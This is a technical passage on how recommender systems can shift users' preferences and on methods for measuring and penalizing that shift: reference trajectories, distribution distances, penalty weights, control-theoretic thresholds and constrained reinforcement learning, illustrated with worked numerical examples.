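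Another remedy is to reset the reference to the user's current preferences at each decision, as Farquhar and colleagues allow. They give a toy example in which an agent will not push a person off a path to clear a short cut, but takes the short cut if the person is already out of the way. Resetting would likewise let the recommender serve the new political interest at once, but it would also accept every shift the recommender had already caused. A policy that moved a user by 5° per step would take them from 130° to 270° in 28 steps without ever being more than 5° from its reference.

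### Users whom earlier recommenders have changed

The same trade-off arises when a platform introduces a shift penalty for people who have used it for years. If the designer treats their present preferences as the initial ones, the penalty preserves any changes earlier recommenders made to them. In an example from the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, this choice would lock in Bob, who already believes in conspiracy theories. The best policy would keep showing him the material and pull him back if he drifted away. Periodically updating the model of his preferences doesn't necessarily help, since the converted Bob may ask for more of the same material.

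Starting the natural shift from the user's present preferences may not help either. In the simulation, the rule that makes 270° repellent to a user at 130° also means that a user whom a recommender has already moved to 270° would value staying there at about 0.86 and moving to 80° at about −0.35. Random slates would probably leave that user at 270°, so the penalty would measure no shift.

Replaying the user's history from the first logged step can show that their preferences would otherwise have been near 80°, but it leaves out the influence of other platforms and anything before the log began. A recommender that has to match preferences at 80° will show this user things they now dislike, and it has a new incentive to change their preferences back. This resembles offsetting, and the user may not want it.

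Kanwal and Tran accept that a reference without intervention is insufficient when people are already on a harmful course, such as addiction. Limiting manipulation and repairing damage require different references, so the designer has to decide which the system is for.

### Harmless policies outside the list

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that any list of trusted shifts is unlikely to be complete, so their method will also penalize some safe policies, including ones that help users discover new interests. If a platform has 10,000 equally common topics and a slate holds 20 items, about one random slate in 500 will include a gardening video. Hardly anyone would become a gardener that way, so a recommender that identifies likely gardeners and introduces them to the subject is penalized.

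Carroll and colleagues are more pessimistic in their 2024 paper. They argue that tying a system to the natural course of preferences means giving up on helping people improve on that course. They also tested a strict version, in which preferences must develop exactly as they would without the system. In most of their small examples, the only optimal policy was to do nothing.

They propose an alternative that compares outcomes instead of preferences. A policy is acceptable if every set of preferences the user could come to hold would rate it at least as highly as inaction:

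EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction), for every θ

Here θ stands for one such set of preferences, π for the policy, and EU_θ for the expected total reward as judged by θ. The designer picks one of the acceptable policies. No other acceptable policy may be better than it by some preferences and at least as good by all the others. Preferences may shift by any amount, as long as no version of the user objects to the result. The rule needs no list of trusted shifts, but a single version's objection blocks a policy. The original Bob would reject any exposure to conspiracy theories, so in his case only inaction is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when nothing else is acceptable, designers may need to ask whether they should build the system at all.

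## Measuring the distance between two courses of preference

To train against a reference trajectory, a designer needs a number for how far a user's preferences have moved from it. Carroll and colleagues get this number from the engagement reward. At each step they take the item the user chose and score it twice, once with the preferences the user has under the policy and once with the reference preferences for the same step. The distance is the difference between these scores, averaged over the choices the user might make and summed over time:

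D = Σₜ E[*xₜ·uₜ* − *xₜ·rₜ*]

Here *xₜ* is the chosen item, *uₜ* is the user's preferences under the policy, and *rₜ* is the reference preferences. The distance is large when the user enjoys items that would have bored or repelled them under the reference preferences.

### A distance that can be negative

On the simulated circle, engagement is the cosine of the angle between user and item. Suppose the reference is at 130° and the policy has moved the user to 270°, 140° away. The distance for one step then depends on which item the user picks.

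| Chosen item | Engagement at 270° (user) | Engagement at 130° (reference) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270° | 1.00 | −0.77 | 1.77 |
| 200° | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 130° | −0.77 | 1.00 | −1.77 |

The user's preferences are equally far from the reference in every row. Carroll and colleagues call their distance a metric, but unlike a mathematical metric, it can be negative, and it can be zero when the two things compared differ. Its maximum, about 1.88, is unexpectedly for an item at 290°, because the user still likes that item and the reference preferences rate it even lower than an item at 270°.

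The formula therefore measures how much the recommendations exploit a shift rather than its size. That is close to the right quantity for a recommender with an incentive to change people, because it gains from moving a user to 270° only if it then supplies items the user likes there, and each of those items adds to the distance. The formula is less suited to measuring side effects. If a policy moves a user to 270° and the user then picks only items near 200°, the distance stays near zero although the user's tastes have changed completely.

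Steps can also cancel each other out. If a user at 270° alternates between choosing items at 270° and at 130°, the total is zero over any even number of steps. This matters most for a designer setting a shift limit, because a policy could stay under it by offsetting the steps that exploit a shift with steps that suit the reference.

Such cases are probably rarer than they sound, because the score depends partly on what users pick. From an evenly mixed slate, a simulated user at 270° mostly picks items near 270°, and the expected distance is 0.86 × 1.77, or about 1.53 per step. The trained policies in the simulation could choose among six broad slates, each a bell curve with a standard deviation of 60°. Even if a slate of that width is centred at 120°, the same user's choices give a distance of about 1.0. When users choose less consistently, their picks depend more on the slate. For a user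 at 80°, who chooses much more randomly, a slate centred at 180° makes the distance negative. A real platform can show much narrower slates.

Carroll and colleagues say that a designer could easily substitute another distance. Theirs has the practical advantage of using the same units as engagement, so it combines easily with the reward.

### Comparing the preferences directly

The obvious alternative leaves the items out. Squared distance adds up the squared differences between the two lists of weights:

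‖*u* − *r*‖² = Σᵢ (*uᵢ* − *rᵢ*)²

Cosine distance depends only on the angle between the lists, where ‖*u*‖ is the length of *u*:

1 − *u·r* / (‖*u*‖ ‖*r*‖)

For preferences at 270° and a reference at 130°, the squared distance is 3.53 and the cosine distance is 1.77. Squared distance is always twice cosine distance on the circle, because every preference vector there has length one. Cosine distance also equals Carroll and colleagues' score when the chosen item matches the user perfectly. If the user picks something else, their score falls but the two distances don't.

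When preferences can vary in length, the two measures can disagree. If a user's weight on jazz rises from 1 to 5 and all their other weights stay at zero, the cosine distance is 0 and the squared distance is 16. Cosine distance therefore misses a change that a designer worried about compulsive use would want to detect. This change cannot occur in Carroll and colleagues' simulated users, whose preferences always have length one. A similar choice arises in *Coevolution of Opinion Dynamics and Recommendation System* (2024), which models a recommender that shows users the opinions of people similar to them. The paper defines similarity both by distance and by angle.

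Mariano and Frasca measure the squared distance between people's opinions and the opinions they would settle at without recommendations. They multiply each squared difference by a weight for that user and topic, then add up the results over time. The weights let a platform penalize a shift in political opinion more heavily than one in musical taste. Squaring increases the penalty for brief, large departures relative to long, small ones, so a departure of 0.4 that lasts one day adds as much to the total as a departure of 0.1 that lasts sixteen days.

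Adding up the distances over time also counts differences in timing, whichever distance the designer uses. Suppose the reference moves steadily from 130° to 80° over ten steps, while the policy takes the user to 80° in five equal steps and leaves them there. The gaps add up to 125°, although both courses pass through the same preferences and end in the same place. A designer who doesn't mind users arriving early could compare only the final preferences, but would then miss anything that happened on the way.

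A penalty on extreme opinions measures how far a user's opinion is from neutral, not how far the recommender has moved it. *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization* (Chandrasekaran, De Pasquale and colleagues, 2024) places opinions on a scale from −1 to 1 and penalizes the squared distance from a neutral band around zero. If the band runs from −0.2 to 0.2, a user who has always been at 0.8 incurs a penalty of 0.36. If the recommender moves that user to 0.2, the penalty falls to zero, although the user's opinion has moved by 0.6.

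### Distances between distributions

The user model's belief about a person gives each bin on the circle a probability. A platform can also describe a whole population by the share of users in each bin. Both cases need a distance between two distributions, *p* under the policy and *q* under the reference. Gibbs and Su (2002) review ten such measures in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* and show that the choice of measure can strongly affect how quickly one distribution seems to approach another.

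Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two probabilities bin by bin:

KL(*p*‖*q*) = Σᵢ *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ* / *qᵢ*)

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(*p*, *q*) = ½ Σᵢ |*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*|

Wasserstein distance takes into account how far apart the bins are. It is the smallest average distance that people would have to travel to turn one distribution into the other:

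W(*p*, *q*) = min Σᵢⱼ γᵢⱼ *d*(*i*, *j*)

Here γᵢⱼ is the share of the population that moves from bin *i* to bin *j*, and *d* is the distance between the bins. The minimum is over all ways of assigning starting points to end points. On a circle, *d* is the length of the shorter way round, as in *Wasserstein projection estimators for circular distributions* (2025), so it is never more than 180°.

Suppose everyone in a population has preferences at 130°. One recommender moves them all to 140°, and another moves them all to 310°, the opposite side of the circle. For both recommenders, KL divergence is infinite, because everyone is now in a bin that was empty under the reference, and total variation is 1, its maximum. The Wasserstein distance is 10° for the first recommender and 180° for the second.

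A designer can avoid an infinite KL divergence by spreading a small share of each distribution evenly over all the bins. KL divergence is then about 8.1 for both moves with a 1% share and about 10.5 for both with 0.1%, so it depends on the amount of smoothing but still not on how far anyone moved. Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, is always finite. But as *GAIT* (2019) shows in a similar example, it equals ln 2, or about 0.69, for any two distributions that do not overlap.

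This flatness makes training harder. *Wasserstein GAN* (2017), a paper on training networks to imitate data, gives the example of a model that has to bring two parallel lines together. The Wasserstein distance shrinks as the lines approach each other, while the other measures do not change until the lines coincide. Similarly, in the example above, a total variation penalty would not fall if a recommender reduced a shift from 180° to 10°.

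Real groups are more spread out, so KL divergence and total variation do respond to the size of a shift, up to a point. Take a bell-shaped group with a standard deviation of 20°, like the simulated users at the start, and treat the circle as a straight line. Total variation is 0.20 if the whole group moves by 10°, 0.87 if it moves by 60° and 0.99 if it moves by 100°. Its maximum is 1, so larger moves add almost nothing. KL divergence keeps growing, as the square of the shift divided by twice the variance, so it depends on the group's spread as well as the distance. A shift of 10° scores 0.125 when the standard deviation is 20° and 12.5 when it is 2°. If the distributions are beliefs about one person, the penalty for the same shift would rise a hundredfold as the user model became that much more certain.

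KL divergence also depends on which distribution comes first. Suppose the reference user watches only jazz videos, and under the policy the user spends 10% of their time on gardening videos. KL(*p*‖*q*) is infinite because gardening has probability zero under the reference, while KL(*q*‖*p*) is only 0.105. If the policy instead removes a 10% interest in gardening, the values swap. Putting the policy first therefore penalizes new interests heavily and lost ones only slightly, and the reverse order does the opposite. Total variation is 0.1 in both cases.

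Wasserstein distance avoids these problems but requires a distance between every pair of tastes. Distance is fairly natural on a political scale from left to right, though the scale should be a line, since a circle would put the far left next to the far right. The distance between jazz and football is much less clear. A platform could measure the distance between their features, but harmless and harmful content may have similar features. For example, dieting advice might be very close to material that encourages eating disorders.

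KL divergence or total variation may be the better choice when there is no sensible distance between categories. Kanwal and Tran discuss a related problem, how to measure conflict between a person's passing wants and lasting values, and argue that the measure should depend on how a model represents preferences. They suggest Jensen–Shannon divergence when each set of preferences gives probabilities of actions. If a designer trusts only the order of a person's preferences, they suggest Kendall's tau, which reflects how many pairs two rankings put in opposite orders.

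In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) used KL divergence to compare each user's current mix of 18 movie genres with their initial mix. They started from the ratings of 6,040 users and simulated 20 rounds in which users picked from recommended films and the system learned from those picks. The divergence, measured each round, increased over time for all three algorithms they tried. They point out that it tracks how the system represents users' tastes, and that users' actual tastes may not have changed. A user with fixed preferences who accepts popular films because they top the list would still show a growing divergence, and a distance computed from behaviour alone can't distinguish this from a real shift.

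### Individuals and populations

Suppose half of a population has preferences at 130° and the other half at 270°, and a recommender makes the two halves swap preferences. Every user's preferences move by 140°, but the population's distribution of preferences does not change.

| Measure | Everyone moves from 130° to 140° | Everyone moves from 130° to 310° | Halves at 130° and 270° swap |
|---|---|---|---|
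| Squared distance, average per user | 0.03 | 4 | 3.53 |
| Cosine distance, average per user | 0.015 | 2 | 1.77 |
| KL divergence, population | infinite | infinite | 0 |
| Total variation, population | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wasserstein distance, population | 10° | 180° | 0° |

Wasserstein distance fails here because it matches starting points to end points in whichever way gives the smallest average distance. Matching each user's starting point to their own end point is only one of the possible ways, so the Wasserstein distance between populations can be much smaller than the average distance individuals moved, but never larger.

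Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan (2023), in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, show that an ordinary feedback loop can produce this gap. In their model, a user's next opinion is a weighted mixture of their initial opinion, their current opinion and the latest recommendation. In the simplest case, the system draws one recommendation at random for each user and repeats it indefinitely. The user's opinion settles at

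η*x*₀ + (1 − η)*u*₀

where *x*₀ is the initial opinion, *u*₀ is here the recommendation, and η is the share of the initial opinion that survives. If initial opinions and recommendations follow the same bell curve around zero, with standard deviation σ, both kinds of change have exact formulas. The population distance is σ(1 − √(η² + (1 − η)²)), using a version of Wasserstein distance that squares the distances before averaging and then takes the square root. The typical shift of an individual, averaged in the same way, is √2(1 − η)σ.

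With η at 0.5, the population distance is 0.29σ and the individual shift is 0.71σ. With η at 0.1, the population distance falls to 0.09σ while the individual shift rises to 1.27σ. At η = 0, the population looks exactly as it did at the start, although each user's opinion is unrelated to their original one.

Lanzetti and colleagues also simulated a system that regularly tries a new random recommendation and keeps whichever has earned the most reward. When users were weakly attached to their initial opinions, the settings with the largest individual shifts tended to have the smallest population shifts, and vice versa. The pattern faded as attachment grew. Lanzetti and colleagues warn that surveys such as exit polls could miss large changes in individual beliefs. The simulated system draws its recommendations from a distribution unrelated to the user, which probably rearranges opinions among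 users more than a well-personalized recommender would. Still, the example shows that stable opinions across a population don't prove that a recommender has left individual users' opinions unchanged.

Carroll and colleagues' shift penalty would detect the swap, because it compares each user with a prediction for that same user. If the halves of the population at 130° and 270° swapped tastes and then chose items to match, each user would add 1.77 to the distance at each step.

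However, distances per user can understate other changes, such as a loss of variety. If a bell-shaped group with a standard deviation of 20° collapses to its centre, the average user moves by only 16°, the same as if the whole group had shifted by 16° and stayed as varied as before. KL(*p*‖*q*), a population measure, distinguishes the two cases, at about 1.6 for the collapse and 0.3 for the shift. Such a collapse is a realistic concern, since long-horizon training gathered simulated users at one spot, and Mansoury and colleagues found that the genre mixes of men and women became much more alike while individuals moved away from their own initial mixes. A designer who cares about diversity would have to measure both individual and population changes.

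### When the reference is uncertain

The user model supplies a distribution over possible references, rather than the known set of preferences assumed so far, and Carroll and colleagues average the distance over that distribution.

This average isn't zero even when the policy does what the reference policy would do. Suppose a user's preferences under both policies follow the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 20°. The preferences under the two policies are then independent draws from one distribution, and they usually differ. The expected squared distance is about 0.23, the same as for a fixed shift of 28°. A policy that holds the user at the centre of the curve scores only 0.12, so it looks safer than the reference policy. The penalty would therefore reward the recommender for suppressing ordinary variation in how people develop, which is a form of interference.

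Carroll and colleagues' distance has the same flaw when users choose items that match their tastes, with corresponding values of 0.11 and 0.06. A designer could subtract the reference policy's own score, which sets the right zero point but still rewards holding people at the centre. Comparing the two predicted distributions as wholes works better, since KL divergence, total variation and Wasserstein distance are all zero when the distributions are equal.

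Averaging over references also discards information. Carroll and colleagues' distance is linear in the reference preferences, so it depends only on their mean. Suppose that under random slates a user would become either a strong supporter of some cause, at 40°, or a strong opponent, at 220°, with equal probability. These directions cancel, so the mean is zero. One policy could make the user a supporter, while another could move them to 130°, which is not a predicted outcome. If the user then chooses items that match their new preferences, both policies have a distance of exactly 1 per step.

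Squared distance doesn't distinguish the two policies either, because its average over the possible references equals the squared distance from their mean plus a constant that the policy can't change. That average is 2 for both policies. Kanwal and Tran's proposal to add up the divergence between expected preferences under a policy and under a baseline has a similar problem. A policy that turned half of a group into supporters and half into opponents could have the same expected preferences as one that left everybody undecided.

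Even Wasserstein distance is the same, 90°, for the supporter and the user at 130°. Matching the reference would mean moving half of the probability by 180° for the supporter and all of it by 90° for the other user. Total variation does separate them, at 0.5 for the supporter and 1 for the user at 130°. So does the distance to the nearest possible reference outcome, which is 0° for the supporter and 90° for the other user. But that distance is zero for any outcome that the reference policy might have produced, however unlikely. A recommender could therefore push every user towards whichever of those outcomes earned the most engagement and keep the distance at zero.

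## Adding a shift penalty to the engagement reward

Once a designer can measure how far a user's preferences are from a reference trajectory, the simplest way to use the number is to charge for it. Carroll and colleagues measure distance in units of engagement, so the penalty weight works as an exchange rate. At a weight of 0.2, a unit of distance costs the recommender a fifth of a unit of engagement. They charge for distance from two references: the user's initial preferences, *u*₀, and the preferences *nₜ* that the user would have at step *t* under random slates. With penalty weights *a* and *b*, training maximizes

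Σₜ E[*xₜ·uₜ*] − *a* Σₜ E[*xₜ·uₜ* − *xₜ·u*₀] − *b* Σₜ E[*xₜ·uₜ* − *xₜ·nₜ*]

### From a penalty to a weighted average

Each distance is a difference between two engagement scores, so current engagement, *xₜ·uₜ*, appears in all three sums. Collecting the terms gives

Σₜ E[(1 − *a* − *b*) *xₜ·uₜ* + *a* *xₜ·u*₀ + *b* *xₜ·nₜ*]

The reward is now a weighted average of three scores for each chosen item, one for each set of preferences, with no separate penalty terms. Because engagement is linear in the preferences, the reward also equals the engagement of an imaginary user whose preferences are the same weighted average of *uₜ*, *u*₀ and *nₜ*.

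Carroll and colleagues write the result with a weight of 1 on current engagement and adjustable weights on the other two scores. This amounts to dividing everything by 1 − *a* − *b*, which doesn't change the best policy as long as the divisor is positive. Their experiments weighted the three scores equally, so *a* = *b* = 1/3.

The table shows how the reward changes as the weights rise. The last column gives the item that would earn the highest reward if chosen by a user whose preferences are now at 180°, with both references at 130°.

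| *a* = *b* | Weight on current engagement | Best item for this user |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 171° |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 155° |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 146° |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 135° |
| 0.5 | 0 | 130° |
| 0.6 | −0.2 | 122° |

When *a* + *b* = 1, current engagement drops out and only the references count. The user's present tastes still affect the reward, because the user picks the item. A long-horizon policy can therefore get more reward by moving those tastes towards the references, so that the user picks items that score highly under the references.

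When the penalty weight is above 1, training rewards the policy for lowering current engagement. The references lie between the user and the best item in the last row, and the user would like that item less than one at 130°. This happens because Carroll and colleagues' distance can be negative, which can turn the penalty into a bonus. With squared or cosine distance, current engagement would keep its full weight no matter how high the penalty weight is.

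The penalty weight *a* can also be too low to remove the incentive to shift preferences. Suppose the only reference stays at 80° and the recommender always shows an evenly mixed slate. A simulated user who also stays at 80° earns it about 0.45 per step at any weight, since the current and reference scores are equal. If the recommender has moved the user to 270°, current engagement is about 0.86, but the same choices score −0.85 under the reference. The reward is then 0.86 − 1.71*a*, which falls below 0.45 only when *a* exceeds about 0.24, so at a weight of 0.2 the recommender would still gain from the shift. Slates suited to each user narrow the engagement gap between shifted and unshifted users, so a smaller weight would be enough.

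Equal weighting is well above this level. If a user has moved to 270° while the references are at 130° and 80°, an item that matches the user perfectly earns (1 − 0.77 − 0.98)/3, or about −0.25. Without the penalty, it would earn 1.

### Training with simulated users

An unfinished policy could cause the very shifts that the penalty is meant to prevent, so Carroll and colleagues propose training it on simulated users. The networks that predict choices and preferences are already trained at this point and do not change. For each simulated user, the policy picks a first slate without any history, and the simulation draws a first choice from the network's prior over users. At every later step:

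1. The initial-preference network estimates *u*₀ from the slates and choices so far.
2. The forward network estimates the user's current preferences.
3. The replay network estimates the preferences that the same user would have by now under random slates.
4. The policy picks a slate, and the simulation draws a choice using the forward network's belief and the choice model.
5. The simulation scores the chosen item against all three estimates and combines the scores into the reward.

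Suppose we know exactly that the user's current preferences are at 150°, the initial ones at 130°, and those under natural shift at 100°. With equal weights, an item at 150° gets a reward of (1 + 0.94 + 0.64)/3 = 0.86, and an item at 120° gets (0.87 + 0.98 + 0.94)/3 = 0.93. The policy learns to offer the item at 120°, although the user would slightly prefer the one at 150°.

The estimate of *u*₀ improves during the episode. At the second step it is based on a single choice, so the penalty compares the user with roughly the average new user. This does little harm in the simulation, where everyone starts near 130°, but it would matter more on a platform where new users' tastes vary widely.

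The policy then learns from the simulated episodes through proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO compares the total reward that followed each slate with the total predicted for that situation. It raises the probability of slates that did better than predicted and lowers the probability of the others. It also limits each update to keep training stable. With the setting that Carroll and colleagues chose, an update gains nothing from changing a slate's probability by more than half. The simulation then produces new episodes with the updated policy, and the cycle repeats.

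Because the user's preferences are hidden, the policy needs a memory of what the user has seen and chosen. Carroll and colleagues use a small recurrent network, which carries this information from step to step. They also give it estimates of the user's initial, current and natural-shift preferences. In principle the network could infer these from the history, so the extra inputs speed up training without changing which policy is best. Training took less than half an hour on a laptop, though the policy chose among only six slates.

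The myopic version uses the same penalized reward with the discount factor γ set to 0 instead of 0.99. Earlier slates have already shaped the user's current preferences, and the two references do not depend on what the policy shows, so the policy can only pick the slate whose likely choice best fits the weighted average of the current preferences and the two references. Suppose one slate gives 0.05 more reward now but shifts the user so that each of the next nine steps gives 0.1 less. The long-horizon policy avoids this slate because the discounted future loss is about 0.86, while the myopic policy picks it. The penalty therefore lowers the myopic policy's reward for past shifts but gives it no incentive to prevent new ones, and Carroll and colleagues describe its behaviour under the penalty as "somewhat arbitrary".

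The published training algorithm adds the distance to the engagement reward, whereas the derivation subtracts it, so anyone reimplementing the method should check the sign. If a policy moves a user from a reference of 130° to 270° and shows a perfectly matching item, the printed line gives a reward of 1 + 1.77 = 2.77, compared with 1 for a user who has not moved. A recommender trained on it would have a stronger incentive to shift preferences than one trained on engagement alone. The plus sign is almost certainly a misprint, since the penalized policies in the experiments kept users closer to the references. The printed line also omits the penalty weight. With a minus sign and an implied weight of 1, current engagement would cancel out, leaving only the reference score.

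### A quadratic penalty on opinions

Mariano and Frasca put a similar trade-off into the language of control theory, which studies how to steer systems that change over time. A platform chooses the stance *w* that its recommendations express on a topic, and the user has an opinion *x* on the same scale, where 0 is neutral. (In this model *x* is an opinion rather than an item.) For one user and one topic, the cost per unit of time is

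−*e* *x* *w* + *p* *x*² + *k* (*x* − *x*ₑq)² + *c* *w*²

The platform minimizes the total cost over an unlimited future, so engagement has a minus sign. As in Carroll and colleagues' model, engagement is the product of what the user likes and what the platform shows. The engagement weight *e* rewards recommendations that agree with the user, most of all when the opinion and the recommendation are both strong. The polarization weight *p* penalizes the distance of the user's opinion from neutral, and the departure weight *k* penalizes its distance from *x*ₑq, the opinion the user would settle at without recommendations. The exposure weight *c* penalizes strong recommendations.

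Opinions change linearly and the cost consists mostly of squares and products, so this is a linear-quadratic problem, a type that engineers have studied for decades. The standard theory guarantees a well-behaved solution if the quadratic part of the cost is positive for every opinion and recommendation other than zero. Let *q* = *p* + *k* be the total state penalty, meaning the penalty on the opinion itself. Completing the square gives

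*q* *x*² − *e* *x* *w* + *c* *w*² = *c* (*w* − *e* *x*/2*c*)² + (*q* − *e*²/4*c*) *x*²

The first term on the right is zero when the platform recommends *w* = *e* *x*/2*c*. The whole expression is therefore always positive only if

*q* > *e*²/4*c*

With an exposure weight of 1, an engagement weight of 2 requires a state penalty above 1, and an engagement weight of 4 requires a penalty above 4. Doubling the engagement weight quadruples the penalty needed, while doubling the exposure weight halves it.

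At the recommendation *e* *x*/2*c*, the engagement term is *e*²*x*²/2*c* and the exposure term subtracts half of that, so the platform's net gain is *e*²*x*²/4*c*. This gain and the state penalty *q* *x*² both grow with the square of the opinion, so if the gain exceeds the penalty for a mild opinion, it also does for an extreme one. The best immediate recommendation also becomes more extreme as the engagement weight rises. With *c* = 1, it equals the user's own opinion at a weight of 2 and is twice as extreme at a weight of 4.

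### When the penalties are too weak

At or below the threshold, minimizing the cost can fail in several ways. Mariano and Frasca (2026) work through five examples in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*.

In one of them, the platform has no best policy at all. In terms of the four weights above, the topic that causes the trouble has an engagement weight of 4, an exposure weight of 1 and a state penalty of 3, where the threshold is 4. The user's inner belief is neutral and pulls the opinion back towards 0, so the opinion changes at the rate *w* − 3*x*. Starting from an opinion of 1, the platform can let it fade at different speeds:

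| Recommendation | How fast the opinion fades | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9*x* | 10% per unit of time | −0.95 |
| 2.99*x* | 1% per unit of time | −0.995 |
| 3*x* | not at all | 0 |

Letting the opinion fade more slowly always lowers the total cost, which approaches −1 but never reaches it. If the platform stops the fading altogether, however, engagement and the penalties cancel exactly at every moment and the total cost jumps to 0. An optimizer would probably return a policy with very slow fading, and how slow would depend on when the optimizer stopped.

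In another example, which also appears in their earlier paper, an optimal policy exists but opinions grow without limit. The user has two linked topics, and the state penalty is exactly at the threshold for both. An engagement weight of 5, an exposure weight of 1 and a state penalty of 6.25 would fit this example. If the platform recommends 2.5*x* on each topic, where *x* is the user's opinion on that topic, it gains 12.5*x*² in engagement and loses 12.5*x*² in penalties. The net reward is zero however extreme the opinions become, and any other recommendation gives a lower reward, so the optimal policy never counteracts the growth. If the topics reinforce each other with a strength of 0.25, opinions that lean the same way on both topics more than double with each unit of time.

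Being exactly at the threshold can be harmless. With an engagement weight of 2 and a state penalty of 1, the platform recommends the user's own opinion. Recommending it has no effect in this model, and the opinion returns to the user's inner belief.

The growth is unlimited partly because the model sets no maximum on opinions and lets the platform recommend any stance, including one three times as extreme as the user's. Mariano and Frasca acknowledge that real platforms cannot offer arbitrary recommendations and that a realistic model would need to limit them. On a scale from −1 to 1, the same incentive would probably push people to one end and keep them there.

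### Many users and topics

Mariano and Frasca give a quick worst-case test for systems with many users and topics. The smallest polarization weight plus the smallest departure weight must exceed the square of the largest engagement weight, divided by four times the smallest exposure weight. Passing the test guarantees a positive cost, but some designs with a positive cost fail it. Suppose two topics have engagement weights of 2 and 4, state penalties of 1.5 and 5, and exposure weights of 1. Each topic meets its own condition, since 1.5 > 1 and 5 > 4, but the design fails the quick test, which compares 1.5 with 4. When the weight matrices have a compatible structure, a second result gives an exact condition that can be checked separately in each direction.

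Their cost also has a network term that penalizes the platform for showing very different stances to connected users. It imitates collaborative filtering, which recommends what similar users liked. This term lowers the threshold for the state penalty, but only for differences between users. For two connected users with an engagement weight of 4, an exposure weight of 1 and a network weight of 0.5, the state penalty needs to exceed only 2 to control disagreement between them, but it still has to exceed 4 to control opinions they share. When both users receive the same recommendation, the network term is zero, so it does not stop the platform from moving everyone in the same direction.

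One example of this failure has ten users, all connected to each other. The state penalty is exactly at the threshold on the first topic and slightly below it on the second. Under the optimal policy, the differences between users stabilize, but the group's average opinion on the first topic grows exponentially, so a platform that monitored only disagreement would miss the problem.

The *Pathological Regimes* paper adds a further penalty, with weight *m*, on the squared gap between the recommended stance and the user's opinion. The condition for one user and one topic becomes

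*q* > (*e*² + 4*m*(*e* − *c*)) / 4(*c* + *m*)

With an engagement weight of 4 and an exposure weight of 1, the required state penalty falls from 4 to 3.5 when *m* is 1, but it never falls below 3 however large *m* is. With an engagement weight of 2, it stays at 1 because the best immediate recommendation already equals the user's opinion. Penalizing recommendations that are far from the user's opinion therefore helps only a little when the engagement weight is too high.

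### What the penalties allow above the threshold

Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, show that the problem splits into two standard ones when the quadratic part of the cost is always positive. The platform first finds the lowest-cost resting point, a set of opinions and recommendations that would stay constant. It then finds the rule that minimizes the cost of steering opinions there. Each problem has a unique solution, and opinions converge to the resting point. In general, though, the best recommendation for one person depends on the opinions of everyone in the network, so they also design rules that use only local information, with some loss of performance.

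The resting point need not be where users would have settled by themselves. Consider one user and one topic, with an inner belief of 1, which is also the equilibrium without recommendations. Let the pull of the inner belief be as strong as that of the recommendations, with an engagement weight of 2 and an exposure weight of 1. The opinion then rests when *w* = 2*x* − 1, and substituting this into the cost and minimizing gives

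*x* = (1 + *k*)/(*p* + *k*)

| Polarization weight *p* | Departure weight *k* | Resting opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.92 |

All four designs are above the threshold of 1. In the first, the platform makes the user a third more extreme and keeps them there, because the extra engagement outweighs the penalties. In the third, the polarization penalty pulls the user a third of the way to neutral, which is also a shift the user would not have made alone.

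Increasing the departure weight shrinks the shift in both directions, but no finite weight removes it unless *p* is exactly 1. The threshold ensures that opinions settle, but the designer has to solve the whole problem to learn how far from the equilibrium they settle. That distance also changes whenever the platform changes the value it places on engagement.

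## Limiting preference shift with constraints

With a shift penalty, the designer sets a price for moving a user's preferences and finds out afterwards how much movement the recommender thought worth the price. A constraint fixes the size of the shift instead. The designer chooses a shift limit *d* and looks for the recommender policy π that solves

maximize E[total engagement under π], subject to E[*D*(π)] ≤ *d*

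where *D*(π) is the distance between the user's preference trajectory under π and the reference trajectory. If the platform doubles the value it places on engagement, every policy's score doubles, so the best policy within the limit stays the same.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

The standard framework for such problems is the constrained Markov decision process. *Towards Long-term Fairness in Recommendation* (Ge, Liu et al., 2021) describes it as an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which every step also has a cost, and the expected total cost must stay within a limit. A policy that meets the limit is called feasible, and the goal of training is to find the feasible policy with the highest total reward. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit.

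Ge and colleagues use the framework to stop popular items from crowding out the rest, so their cost is the number of popular items in each list. They begin with a cap on every list, say five popular items out of ten, but train with a limit on the discounted total over many lists. Ignoring discounting, a recommender that alternates between lists of ten popular items and lists of none would meet that limit, even though half of its lists would break the cap.

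To limit preference shift, a designer would set the cost at each step to the distance from the reference trajectory. Discounting this cost is a bad idea because the recommender could then meet the limit by postponing the shift. With a discount factor of 0.9, a distance of 10 sixteen steps into the episode counts as only 1.85, which is within a limit of 2. The framework allows different discount factors for reward and cost, so the designer can leave the cost undiscounted.

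### Letting training find the penalty weight

The usual way to train under a limit is to turn it back into a penalty and let training adjust the weight. The Lagrangian combines the objective and the limit in one expression:

*L*(π, λ) = E[engagement] − λ(E[*D*] − *d*)

The multiplier λ, which is never negative, does the job of the penalty weight. Training alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and updating λ itself:

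λ ← max(0, λ + η(E[*D*] − *d*))

where η is a step size. The multiplier rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while there is room to spare. Cai, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation*, credit this alternating scheme to Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, who proved that their version converges.

Any policy that wins under a fixed penalty weight is also the best policy when shift is limited to the amount it causes. A policy with more engagement and no more shift would have scored higher under the penalty. The converse can fail. For example, suppose policy A gets engagement of 8 and shifts users by 10, policy B gets 5 and shifts nobody, and the limit is 2.

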